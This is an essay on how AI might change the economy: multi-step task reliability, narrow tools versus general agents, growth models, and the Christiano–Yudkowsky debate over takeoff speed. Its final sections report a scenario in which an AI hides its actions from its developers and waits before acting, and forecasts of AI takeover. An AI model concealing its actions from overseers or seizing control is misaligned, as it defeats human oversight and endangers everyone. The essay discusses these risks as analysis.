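In one example, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 minutes (the unit is arbitrary), and AI gets them right 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. If each step is assigned separately, it is best for the person to do the first two, and the total is 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to AI, including the middle step it usually gets wrong, takes 15.6 minutes, because each attempt needs only four minutes of human time and about four attempts are enough.

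This works only if the final check reveals mistakes from every earlier step and a failed attempt does no harm. Both conditions hold fairly well for a report or a piece of code with good tests, but not for a payment to the wrong supplier.

The order of the steps therefore matters as well as their number. In an earlier draft, Demirer and colleagues compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand research, slides and examples to AI as a single block of preparation. A tutor does similar things between a student's questions, so each one would need its own check. In a numerical example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. The firm uses AI for half the work when the two steps it does fairly well are adjacent, and for none when they alternate with the other two.

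Their model also has thresholds. In a two-step example, general AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the firm uses no AI, from 0.5 to about 0.92 it gives AI the easier step, and above that it gives AI both steps as a chain. Human time falls from 14 units to about 10.3 as quality rises to about 0.92, then to 4 as it reaches 1. Nearly two thirds of the saving comes from the last 8 percent of the quality scale.

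Time saved doesn't jump at these thresholds, because the firm does equally well there under the old arrangement and the new one. But who does the work changes suddenly, and so does the value of each further improvement. Productivity in this model would therefore start to rise more steeply, but it wouldn't jump. The quality scale is also arbitrary, so a steep rise on it would mean rapid change in calendar time only if AI moved through that range quickly.

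To look for chains in practice, Demirer and colleagues combined a list of about 18,000 tasks in American occupations with records of which tasks people bring to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The list doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they had a language model put them in order. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose order practitioners had written down. They tested three predictions:

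- AI does consecutive steps more often than chance would produce. The average run is 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, so long chains are still rare.
- When similar tasks appear in different occupations, AI is about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do one if it also does the task next to it. AI's use two steps away makes no clear difference.
- Where the steps suited to AI are scattered, it does fewer of them. This holds in the business processes, but the effect in the occupations is too small to distinguish from zero.

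These results support the idea that neighbouring steps are handed to AI together. But they are correlations, and part of the pattern could arise because neighbouring tasks are similar in ways the comparison doesn't capture. The records are conversations matched to a list of tasks, so they don't directly show how any firm has arranged its work. They also don't show whether use jumps when quality crosses a threshold, because that would require following the same firms over time.

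*Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task can make a person better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could take over, because they need the practice. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

### How sudden would uptake be?

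In all of these models, smooth technical progress can lead to late and rapid changes in the use of AI. Suppose a task has no checks along the way, and the error rate per step starts at 10 percent and halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | 5-step job succeeds | 20-step job succeeds | 100-step job succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 59% | 12% | almost never |
| 2 | 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 8% |
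| 4 | 0.6% | 97% | 88% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 99% | 97% | 86% |

If firms insist on 80 percent success, they adopt the system for hundred-step jobs in year 6. In year 4 it still failed almost half the time, and in year 2 it was nearly useless. If most of the economy's value were in jobs of about a hundred steps, AI would have little effect on output for five years and a large one soon afterwards. This would delay *c*ₑ, the date at which AI has the skills for a large economic impact. Dangerous capabilities would then have longer to arrive first, unless an attacker's plan is also a long chain of steps. The visible change would also happen quickly, so a government that waited to see it would have less time to act.

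But the same table gives a reason to doubt that the whole economy would change suddenly. The five-step jobs pass 80 percent in year 2, the twenty-step jobs in year 4 and the hundred-step jobs in year 6. Each change is fairly abrupt for the people who do those jobs, but the total rises over several years because jobs differ in length. Jobs also differ in how much a failure costs, which would spread adoption out further.

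Demirer and colleagues show how this smoothing can happen. In their model, no single firm can substitute one kind of labour for another, but firms differ in how well they use AI. Their combined output follows the smooth production function from the last section, with σ below 1. The proof requires a particular pattern of differences between firms and assumes that they all organise their work in the same way. It shows that abrupt changes inside firms can add up to gradual change overall, but not that they will.

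### Checks, redesign and tolerance for error

Firms also don't have to wait until a system can complete a whole job unaided. Suppose a system gets each of twenty steps right 95 percent of the time. If someone checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten, and the system redoes the steps where mistakes were caught, the chance of a flawless job rises from 36 percent to 90 percent. The firm has to pay for twenty checks at first, but it can drop them one by one as the system improves, so its savings grow gradually.

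Kremer describes how Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure. If their work was acceptable, Rembrandt then painted the face and hands. The least reliable workers could do the early stages because a mistake there wasted little. In Kremer's model, firms with less reliable workers also make simpler products, which involve fewer steps. By the same reasoning, firms would first use unreliable AI for short jobs.

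Some errors matter less than the Challenger example suggests. Kremer notes that clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price, a large loss but far from a total one. Customers may accept many small flaws in a rough translation or a first draft if the price is low enough.

Given time, firms can reorganise work so that mistakes spread less. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, argue that adopting AI can require changes throughout an organisation because the organisation's decisions affect each other. Dividing the organisation into more independent modules reduces this problem. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, discussing Kremer in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, consider O-ring effects strong for an individual worker but much weaker for a whole economy, where there are more ways to substitute. Benzell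 gives the example of space travel, where a single faulty seal can't stop all launches once there are several ways to reach orbit, each with its own weak link.

These adjustments have limits. Checking helps only when it is cheaper than doing the work and the checker can recognise mistakes. Reorganisation is slow, as it was with electric motors, so it may delay the gains even while making them smoother.

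The case for gradual uptake still seems stronger for the economy as a whole. The average chain of 1.45 steps is consistent with it, since people already use AI for short pieces of work, well before it can run long jobs alone. The main exception would be if most long jobs required the same missing ability, such as noticing one's own mistakes. Differences in job length would then do little to spread out adoption, and developers could remove the obstacle in thousands of occupations with a single new model.

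## Does a large economic impact require general agents?

A single model that worked in thousands of occupations could transform an economy, and so might thousands of separate systems that each did only one kind of work. If narrow systems are enough, the economy could change enormously before any system was able to plan and act on its own in many domains. If a large effect requires general agents, the systems that some people fear will already exist when the effect appears.

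### Breadth, autonomy and length

A general agent combines three properties that can exist separately. Breadth is the range of subjects and kinds of work a system can handle. Autonomy is how much it does without a person approving each action. Length is how long a task it can carry out without losing track of the goal.

| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions | Wide | Low, since a person decides what to do with each answer | Minutes |
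| Driverless taxi | Driving only | High | One trip |
| Coding assistant that asks before every change | Software only | Low | Weeks |
| Agent that opens a café | Wide | High | Months |

The task models in the earlier sections include none of these three properties. Their results depend only on which tasks machines do, how well and at what cost. A firm can therefore replace a worker with a system that has only the properties the job requires.

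### Driverless taxis

Software that can do almost nothing else now drives taxis, which is a whole occupation. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered the public driverless rides in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

The cars get some human help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported in February that 3,000 cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. The assistants answer the cars' requests for information but don't drive, and the software can use or reject their advice. Having 70 assistants on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they are never idle. This doesn't include the work of cleaners and mechanics.

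Nobody outside the industry knows how often the assistants step in. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven driverless-car companies, including Waymo, answered questions from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed the figure. Still, there are too few assistants for them to be doing much of the driving.

A taxi driver's shift may last ten hours, but it consists of many short trips, and a wrong turn on one rarely affects the next. So a system can do the whole job without being able to carry out long tasks. Demand for rides is also large enough to pay for years of development, and the same software can run in every car.

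Despite all the investment in it, Waymo's driving system can't load a van or keep a taxi firm's accounts. Its narrowness also shows in how the service spreads. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It had roughly 4,000 cars that month and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Even in California, where it gave a record 1.5 million driverless rides in September, its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

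Driverless taxis show that a job can disappear without a general agent, but we can't infer from them how many other jobs, like taxi driving, divide into short, similar episodes that happen often enough to pay for a dedicated machine.

### The case for many narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler makes the most detailed argument that specialised systems could eventually do everything, a result he calls "comprehensive AI services". People value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every skill. An economy also needs a way to produce new services when people want them. Producing a service is itself a series of tasks: working out what the customer wants, proposing a design, testing it and improving it after complaints. If AI can take over human tasks one by one, it can take over these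 too.

Drexler imagines software that sends each request to the most suitable existing service. If nothing fits, it sends the request to a service that builds new services. The whole collection could then handle any task, although no part of it would have broad goals.

A system with broad knowledge can do a narrow job. Drexler's example is translation, which improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. A translation system could know more than any person about all of these and still do nothing but translate. Drexler concludes from this that general agents "offer no compelling value", because services could do the same work with less risk.

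In the more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares such a collection to the organisations that put people on the Moon. Planners propose competing plans, managers choose between them, and separate teams carry out limited tasks. No single person understands or runs the whole project. AI systems could take over many of these roles without any one system pursuing a long-term goal.

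History offers some evidence that narrow machines can have a large economic impact. An electric motor only turns a shaft, yet motors changed almost every industry because people built different machines around them. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it has so many uses, although each electrical device may have only one. Jones and Tonetti estimate that automation accounts for most American productivity growth since 1950, and almost all of the machines involved were narrow.

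But this growth was slow compared with the rates discussed in the current debate. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, notes that steam, electricity and computing each accelerated growth for a time and then ran into diminishing returns, partly because people still had to do the inventing. Past technologies are good evidence that narrow tools can sustain ordinary growth, but much weaker evidence that such tools could produce growth several times faster.

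### The case for general agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that agents will push tools out of the market. Gwern uses "tool" for an AI that gives a person information to act on, and "agent" for one that acts on its own. Gwern points out that people who ask for directions want to reach their destination without having to drive.

Gwern's main economic argument is that people are slow. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. Here the weak link is the supervisor. The supervisor may also start to make the results worse. In chess played with computer help, people once contributed a great deal by choosing among the computer's suggestions, but by about 2007, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong move increasingly decided games.

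How much human approval slows a business depends on how often it is required. A person who checks every trade holds up the whole business, but a board that approves one factory plan a month hardly slows construction. Drexler similarly argues that speed matters most in small tactical decisions, while quality matters more in strategy. Senior managers could therefore take excellent advice from AI and still make the final decision.

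Gwern also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to give advice and take no action, and that it can learn faster by deciding which data to collect and which experiments to run. This may be right about ability, but it leaves out cost, and a business that needs only one task done doesn't need a system that can also run experiments.

More importantly, Gwern's argument is about autonomy and has little bearing on breadth. A driverless taxi acts on its own, so Gwern would count it as an agent, even though it is a narrow tool in the sense used here. Competition may well remove people from many processes without favouring systems that can do many different jobs.

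A better argument for general systems is the cost of building a separate tool for every task. Suppose a specialised program costs $1 million to develop and saves $10 each time someone uses it. It pays for itself after 100,000 uses. A program for sorting invoices could easily reach that number, but one for settling disputes over shared garden walls might never do so. A general system that needed only an hour of instruction could do such rare jobs profitably. Together, these jobs may make up a large part of the economy, even though each is tiny.

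*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this argument to foundation models, which developers train on a wide range of material and then adapt to particular uses. In its invented example, automating a task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. The two methods cost the same for one task, but for a thousand tasks, separate systems would cost $1,000 trillion and the general model about $2 trillion. Once someone had built the general model, every task worth more than $1 billion to automate would become profitable at the same time.

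The same essay gives reasons why this change might be less sudden and why specialised products would survive. Generality comes in degrees, and a general model is expensive to run, so firms would shrink it to the skills a job needs. A translation service, for example, doesn't need the abilities of a chief executive. The likely result is between the two camps, with developers turning a few broad models into many narrow products. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler reviewed the services model and thought it still fitted reality quite well in the abstract, although language models had developed very differently from anything in the original report.

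Narrow tools also need someone to connect them. A ten-hour job might have twenty steps, with an excellent tool for each one. If a person spends six minutes checking each result and moving it to the next tool, the job still takes at least two hours, however good the tools are. Software can do the connecting when every job follows the same pattern, as it does when it links a taxi booking to a car, a route and a payment. When each job is different, whatever connects the tools needs broad enough understanding to notice when any of them has gone wrong.

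### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma tries to put a number on the difference by comparing two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps researchers but never replaces a worker. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and firms can make as many copies as their computers can run. Total output in Tool World is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65,

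where *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. In Agent World it is

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + ω × *N*))^0.65,

where *N* is the number of AI agents and ω is how many human workers each one can replace, between 1 and 10.

Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. Agents do research themselves, and each does as much as 1 to 20 human researchers. The number of agents depends on how much computing power the economy buys, and spending on it is between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP. The price of computing falls 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also increase the number of agents that each unit of computing power supports, which represents AI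 helping to make more AI.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean GDP in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. Tools raise growth only about 0.2 points above what it would be without AI. In about 2 percent of the runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

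The study gives inconsistent figures for Agent World's GDP in 2045: "nearly four", three and 3.6 times Tool World's. The detailed results give an average of 3.55, so 3.6 is the correct rounded figure. But this average is misleading because a few runs grow explosively, some until Agent World is thousands of times larger than Tool World. An economy growing at 5.8 percent for twenty years ends up only about 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2 percent. At the median rate of 4.6 percent, the ratio is about 1.65, so in a typical run agents make the economy roughly two thirds larger than tools do.

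Much of the gap also follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. Tool World can't grow much faster than its human workers and their ideas allow, which is why Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage "unsurprising". A driverless taxi fits neither world, because it replaces a driver, which no tool in Tool World can do, but unlike the agents in Agent World, it can't do research or any other job. The 0.2-point estimate therefore leaves out most of what narrow automation has done.

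The equation for Agent World doesn't require any individual system to be general, either. *N* could count millions of specialised machines, if together they could replace people in every job. The study is best read as an estimate of the value of unlimited substitutes for human labour. The estimate may be too high, since it assumes that AI is safe and that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much slower if AI workers and people had to work together.

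The results suggest a strong incentive to build agents, whether or not growth requires them. At the median, having AI start helping to multiply itself one year earlier is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. If developers respond to that incentive, general agents could arrive long before narrow tools reach their limits.

### How large an impact?

Whether a large economic impact requires general agents depends on what counts as large. The formula from the second section roughly estimates how much work machines would have to take over.

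| Impact | Output compared with no AI | Share of spending automated, σ = 0.5 | Share of spending automated, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few percent, once | 3% higher | 3% | 7% |
| Growth of 4% a year, not 2%, for ten years | 21% higher | 18% | 36% |
| Growth of 20% a year, not 2%, for ten years | 5 times as high | 80% | 98% |

These figures rest on the same simplifications as the earlier ones, so they are most useful for comparing one row with another.

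Narrow tools could clearly raise output by a few percent, either through several systems like the driverless taxi, each in a large and repetitive occupation, or through modest help with many kinds of office work. Such a gain would not imply that a general agent existed.

Doubling the growth rate is harder because it requires a steady supply of new tools. At σ = 0.5, machines would need to take over nearly 2 percent of the economy, about the size of the American software industry, every year for a decade. At σ = 0.3, they would need to take over about twice as much. Building each tool from scratch would probably be too slow and expensive. Adapting a few broad models to thousands of uses looks much more feasible, and people could still supervise the products and connect them. A doubling therefore probably requires broad underlying models, but it doesn't require systems that run projects alone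 for months. In the "substantial" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, American growth would nearly double for about four years.

In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects automation to come in roughly two phases. In the first, AI takes over particular kinds of work and displaced workers move to others, as in earlier waves of automation. In the second, agents no longer need human help within a field and are good at so many fields that workers have few places left to go. Leicht guesses that perhaps five years will separate the two, because some skills are hard to train and voters will resist. Even if that is right, both phases describe AI in wide use, so a laboratory could have a general agent well before the second phase began.

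Explosive growth would leave very little work for people. With 80 to 98 percent of spending automated, machines would have to do most research, construction and care work as well as office work. Sytsma's simulations show a similar threshold. Growth barely improves when AI makes up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but when AI makes up more than 90 percent, annual growth by 2045 is more than 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World. An economy changing that quickly would also keep creating tasks nobody had planned for. A fixed set of tools would soon have gaps, so machines would need to identify and build missing tools without waiting for people.

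### A collection of tools that can do everything

A collection like that would be the fully developed version of Drexler's services. Drexler accepts that it would amount to general artificial intelligence, and equates the "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" with the "general" in AGI. If a customer asked the collection to open a café, a coordinating service would divide the work among other services. The customer couldn't tell from the results whether one agent or a thousand services had done the work.

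Such a collection of services would therefore have the same effect on the economy as a general agent, but it might pursue goals differently. The services can stop when a job is finished, divide knowledge and authority among themselves, and let people choose what to do next. An agent that keeps the same goal for years and controls its own budget has none of these limits. People could design the services to preserve this difference, but competition would pressure them to let the coordinating service make more and more decisions itself.

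Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and services that work together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. A complete set of services would also make it easier to build a general agent on purpose. Drexler considers systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, a particularly difficult problem.

So even if narrow tools alone produced explosive growth, people would by then have nearly everything they needed to build a general agent. But if driverless taxis and invoice software had added only a few percent to the economy, a general agent might still be many years away.

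## Must growth speed up before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful?

An AI system able to take over the world would probably have weaker predecessors. If people put those to work, the economy might already be growing unusually fast when the powerful system arrived. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, made this argument in a 2018 essay on "takeoff speeds". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. In September 2021 he debated the essay online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects growth to look ordinary until AI kills everyone.

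### Christiano's argument

The argument has three premises:

- Weaker systems come before stronger ones, because a worse version of a technology is easier to build.
- A slightly weaker system has nearly as much impact, both on growth and on military power.
- People put the weaker system to use quickly. Today's AI spreads slowly and extremely powerful AI would spread fast, so Christiano expects the systems in between to take an intermediate time.

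Christiano argues that investors have a reason to build AI that could transform the world before AI that could take it over. If someone can raise the money to train the more powerful system, he reasons, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train the weaker one and collect six months of enormous profits. He expects AI that can produce growth of perhaps 50 percent a year to come before AI that can produce 100 percent, probably by years rather than months or decades.

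Under the test he proposed, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, the test would be trivial, because any year in which output doubles lies inside a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

Even a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would require growth much faster than 3 percent a year. At 3 percent, output takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires 19 percent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. Christiano's version would probably count as "moderate" on Bostrom's scale.

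### The arithmetic of doubling

Even perfectly smooth progress in AI can fail the test. Suppose people produce a constant amount *H*, AI produces *A*, and AI's output multiplies by *g* every year. If AI and people are perfect substitutes, total output is *H* + *A*. It doubles over the coming year when

*H* + *gA* = 2(*H* + *A*), so *A* = *H*/(*g* − 2).

If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do. Total output then goes from 2 to 4 in a year. Four years before that doubling begins, AI produces only 1/81 as much as people, so total output grows from 1.01 to 2 over those four years, just short of doubling. If human output also grew by an ordinary 2 percent a year, total output would more than double over those four years.

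If AI output grows tenfold every year and human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces an eighth as much as people. Total output rises from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output in that year, after rising by only about an eighth over the previous four years.

AI may also make people more productive, in which case the two together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. The last column of the table adds an assumed gain of √(*A* × *H*), chosen purely for illustration.

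| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling begins (substitutes) | Rise in total output over the previous four years (substitutes) | The same rise if AI and people also help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 200% | 185% | 365% |
| 3 times | 100% | 98% | 202% |
| 4 times | 50% | 50% | 111% |
| 10 times | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37% |

Complementarity brings some of the growth forward because it lets even a small amount of AI add noticeably to output. In this example, AI output can quadruple every year and still pass Christiano's test. Christiano thinks some complementarity is almost certain, and gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that one source of it, AI's difficulty with long tasks, is enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Some of his critics think firms will gain so much from removing people altogether that complementarity hardly matters.

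Stricter complementarity could have the opposite effect. In the task models, essential human tasks hold back total output, so a one-year doubling might not happen until machines could do nearly everything, and it might then happen abruptly. Christiano expects no such jump. He argues that by the time people leave a process completely, they will be improving its output only slightly, so removing them will make little difference. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how people disappeared from top-level Go. The disagreement is partly about how evenly machines improve across tasks. Christiano's argument fits a process in which machines get better at every step, but a single step that machines couldn't do for years would leave a real bottleneck to remove.

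Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He later raised this to between 40 and 50 percent, mostly for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and put the chance of a truly sudden jump below 10 percent. By then he thought AI's output was more than tripling every year, though he expected complementarity and other obstacles to slow its effect. He also thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI becomes transformative. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, he thinks the answer depends heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

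### Have slower doublings always come first?

AI Impacts looked for historical precedents for a fast takeoff. For each period of *n* years in which world output doubled, they checked whether it had already doubled over an earlier period of 4*n* years or less. They used estimates listed on Wikipedia, most of them from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and found two apparent exceptions:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
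- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and probably had not doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years.

Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, though it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. This case still passes the test, because a doubling of the required length ended in 1200. The growth after 1300 was also partly a recovery, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

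The longer of these two periods includes the beginnings of agriculture, around 9000 BC. The figures for dates that early seem to rest mainly on population estimates and an assumption that output per person hardly changed. Christiano had intended his threshold to be faster than any precedent, and accepted that he had been wrong. He suspects, though, that better data would make the early accelerations look more gradual.

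The industrial revolution passes the test, but the agricultural revolution apparently fails it. People most often compare transformative AI to these two transitions. Two cases with opposite results are too little evidence for a rule that slower doublings must come first, and both transitions took far longer than anything in the current debate.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful systems have predecessors, but he denies that the predecessors must have a large effect or come much earlier. He points out that a nuclear pile that almost sustained a chain reaction came about an hour before the first one that did.

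Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to have a threshold similar to that of a nuclear chain reaction, so a small improvement in design could separate a system that fizzles out from one that rapidly becomes overwhelming. A nuclear reaction grows if each splitting atom causes more than one other to split, on average, and shrinks if it causes fewer. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction with an average of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size, while one with an average of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold.

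Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is excellent at it. He expected that some system would first double the speed of AI research as a whole, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If a system could become overwhelmingly powerful in a day, he argued, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that one would have done it first. As his one exception, he thought an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research and then suddenly began.

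This reply makes a jump in AI research less plausible, but it doesn't establish that the economy would double over four years before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. If AI research doubled in twelve months, then six, then three and so on, all the doublings would be over within two years. World output would complete a four-year doubling in time only if it had started to accelerate well before research did.

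Yudkowsky also doubts that investors will find the right path early. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else working on transport, and before Bitcoin nobody had built a currency with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thinks the dangerous system could likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a huge industry. Christiano conceded in 2018 that nuclear weapons were the biggest historical exception to his argument, but he thinks large jumps mostly happen where few people have been trying. He attributes the rapid improvement of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory entering a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected competitors to have spent trillions of dollars and taken the easy gains by the time AI is dangerous. His view would move closer to Yudkowsky's, he said, if spending jumped from $100 billion in total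 to $1 trillion in a single year.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considers human evolution the best argument against his view. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less effect on the world. Yudkowsky points out that they don't build spaceships that get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could later design nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities all at once.

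Christiano answers that evolution selected for leaving descendants, not for technological ability, so the ability to do science could rise suddenly as a side effect. He argues that AI developers try to make systems useful at every stage, so an AI at the chimpanzee's level would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that this is only a reason why AI might develop differently, not a reason to think that it will.

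One commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests deciding between them by asking whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at building up a culture. If so, evolution did not make improvements that a developer would have made, and Christiano's answer works. If not, the transition was sharp regardless of what evolution was selecting for, and AI developers might run into a similar one.

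Language models offer some evidence on whether AI that falls short of human ability can still be useful. They became commercially useful long before they could run a business or a laboratory unaided, so AI has not gone through a stage of being nearly human but worthless. This supports Christiano's claim that weaker systems have an impact, but it is much weaker support for his claim that their impact is nearly as large as that of the stronger systems that follow.

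### Rules that block use

A useful system adds little to output if people aren't allowed to use it. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, where designing one can take a day but getting permission to sell it takes years, so faster design barely helps. Perfect translation wouldn't open borders, and robots that could build houses would face the same planning rules as human builders. He imagined a company whose technology could both drive a car and end the world, and the world ending a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

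Christiano replied that self-driving cars would probably be in wide use by then. Waymo's service in 14 cities suggests he was at least partly right. He listed industries that seemed less likely to be blocked everywhere, such as factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. He thought some governments would refuse, but probably not all of them. He also thought the impact could be large without most firms taking part. Google was then about 1 percent of the American economy, and in his scenario it and its peers would grow to between 10 and 20 percent.

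The premise that AI will be put to use quickly also has critics who are optimistic about AI. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely for the next ten to fifteen years and think 4 or 5 percent is more reasonable to expect. At those rates output takes 14 to 18 years to double, so no four-year doubling would occur within their ten to fifteen years. If they are right about growth, and developers still build an overwhelmingly powerful system in the 2030s, it will arrive before the economic acceleration that Christiano's argument predicts.

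Slow adoption also makes world output a poor measure of AI progress. The short post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that very strong AI tools could exist without making everybody rich if governments kept them out of housing and medicine. Kokotajlo objects more generally that the point of no return could come before growth changes at all.

### Ordinary growth until the end

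In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at around 5 percent a year until everyone dies within seconds. He denies expecting it to leap from 3 percent to 3,000 percent first. He reasons partly that an AI able to hide 95 percent of its actions from its developers would have good reason to wait, while one able to hide all of them could act. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its abilities improved smoothly.

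Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for a prediction that would distinguish their views in advance. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before a catastrophe, although perhaps too late to be much help. Yudkowsky considered such growth hard to achieve, mainly for political reasons, but said his model didn't rule it out. If AI clearly caused it, he would regard it as the beginning of what Christiano had predicted. Because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended, they had trouble turning this into a fair bet.

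Christiano eventually concluded that Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to stop even a very capable AI from suddenly earning a great deal of money. This removed the most obvious way to test their disagreement. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the two as often talking past each other and struggling to find predictions they disagreed on. Ordinary growth today doesn't favor either view, because Yudkowsky expects it to last until overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives, and Christiano expects it for as long as such AI is still some years away.

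### The argument in 2026

More people now expect AGI soon, but they still disagree about what would follow. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many who aren't worried about catastrophe expect AGI within a few years but a transformed world only much later. World output is one measure of takeoff, used in Tom Davidson's 2021 report on the subject, but Cotra prefers the speed of progress in physical technology. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics in 2028, this measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields then made in each calendar year.

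On the fast view, AI improves itself through software alone for some months, while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries of progress within months or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve that quickly until machines also automate the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. Signs of that automation would be visible before AI could fully replace scientists, although the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff and think AI will perhaps add half a percentage point to growth. Christiano's argument is much stronger if AI needs physical industry to improve, because factories, power stations and robots take time to build and count towards measured output.

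Christiano has become much more worried about the near future. In November 2026, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he gave lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the important decisions, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

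In a November 2026 interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. His main short-term worry was the growing automation of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world ten years earlier, apart from the timing.

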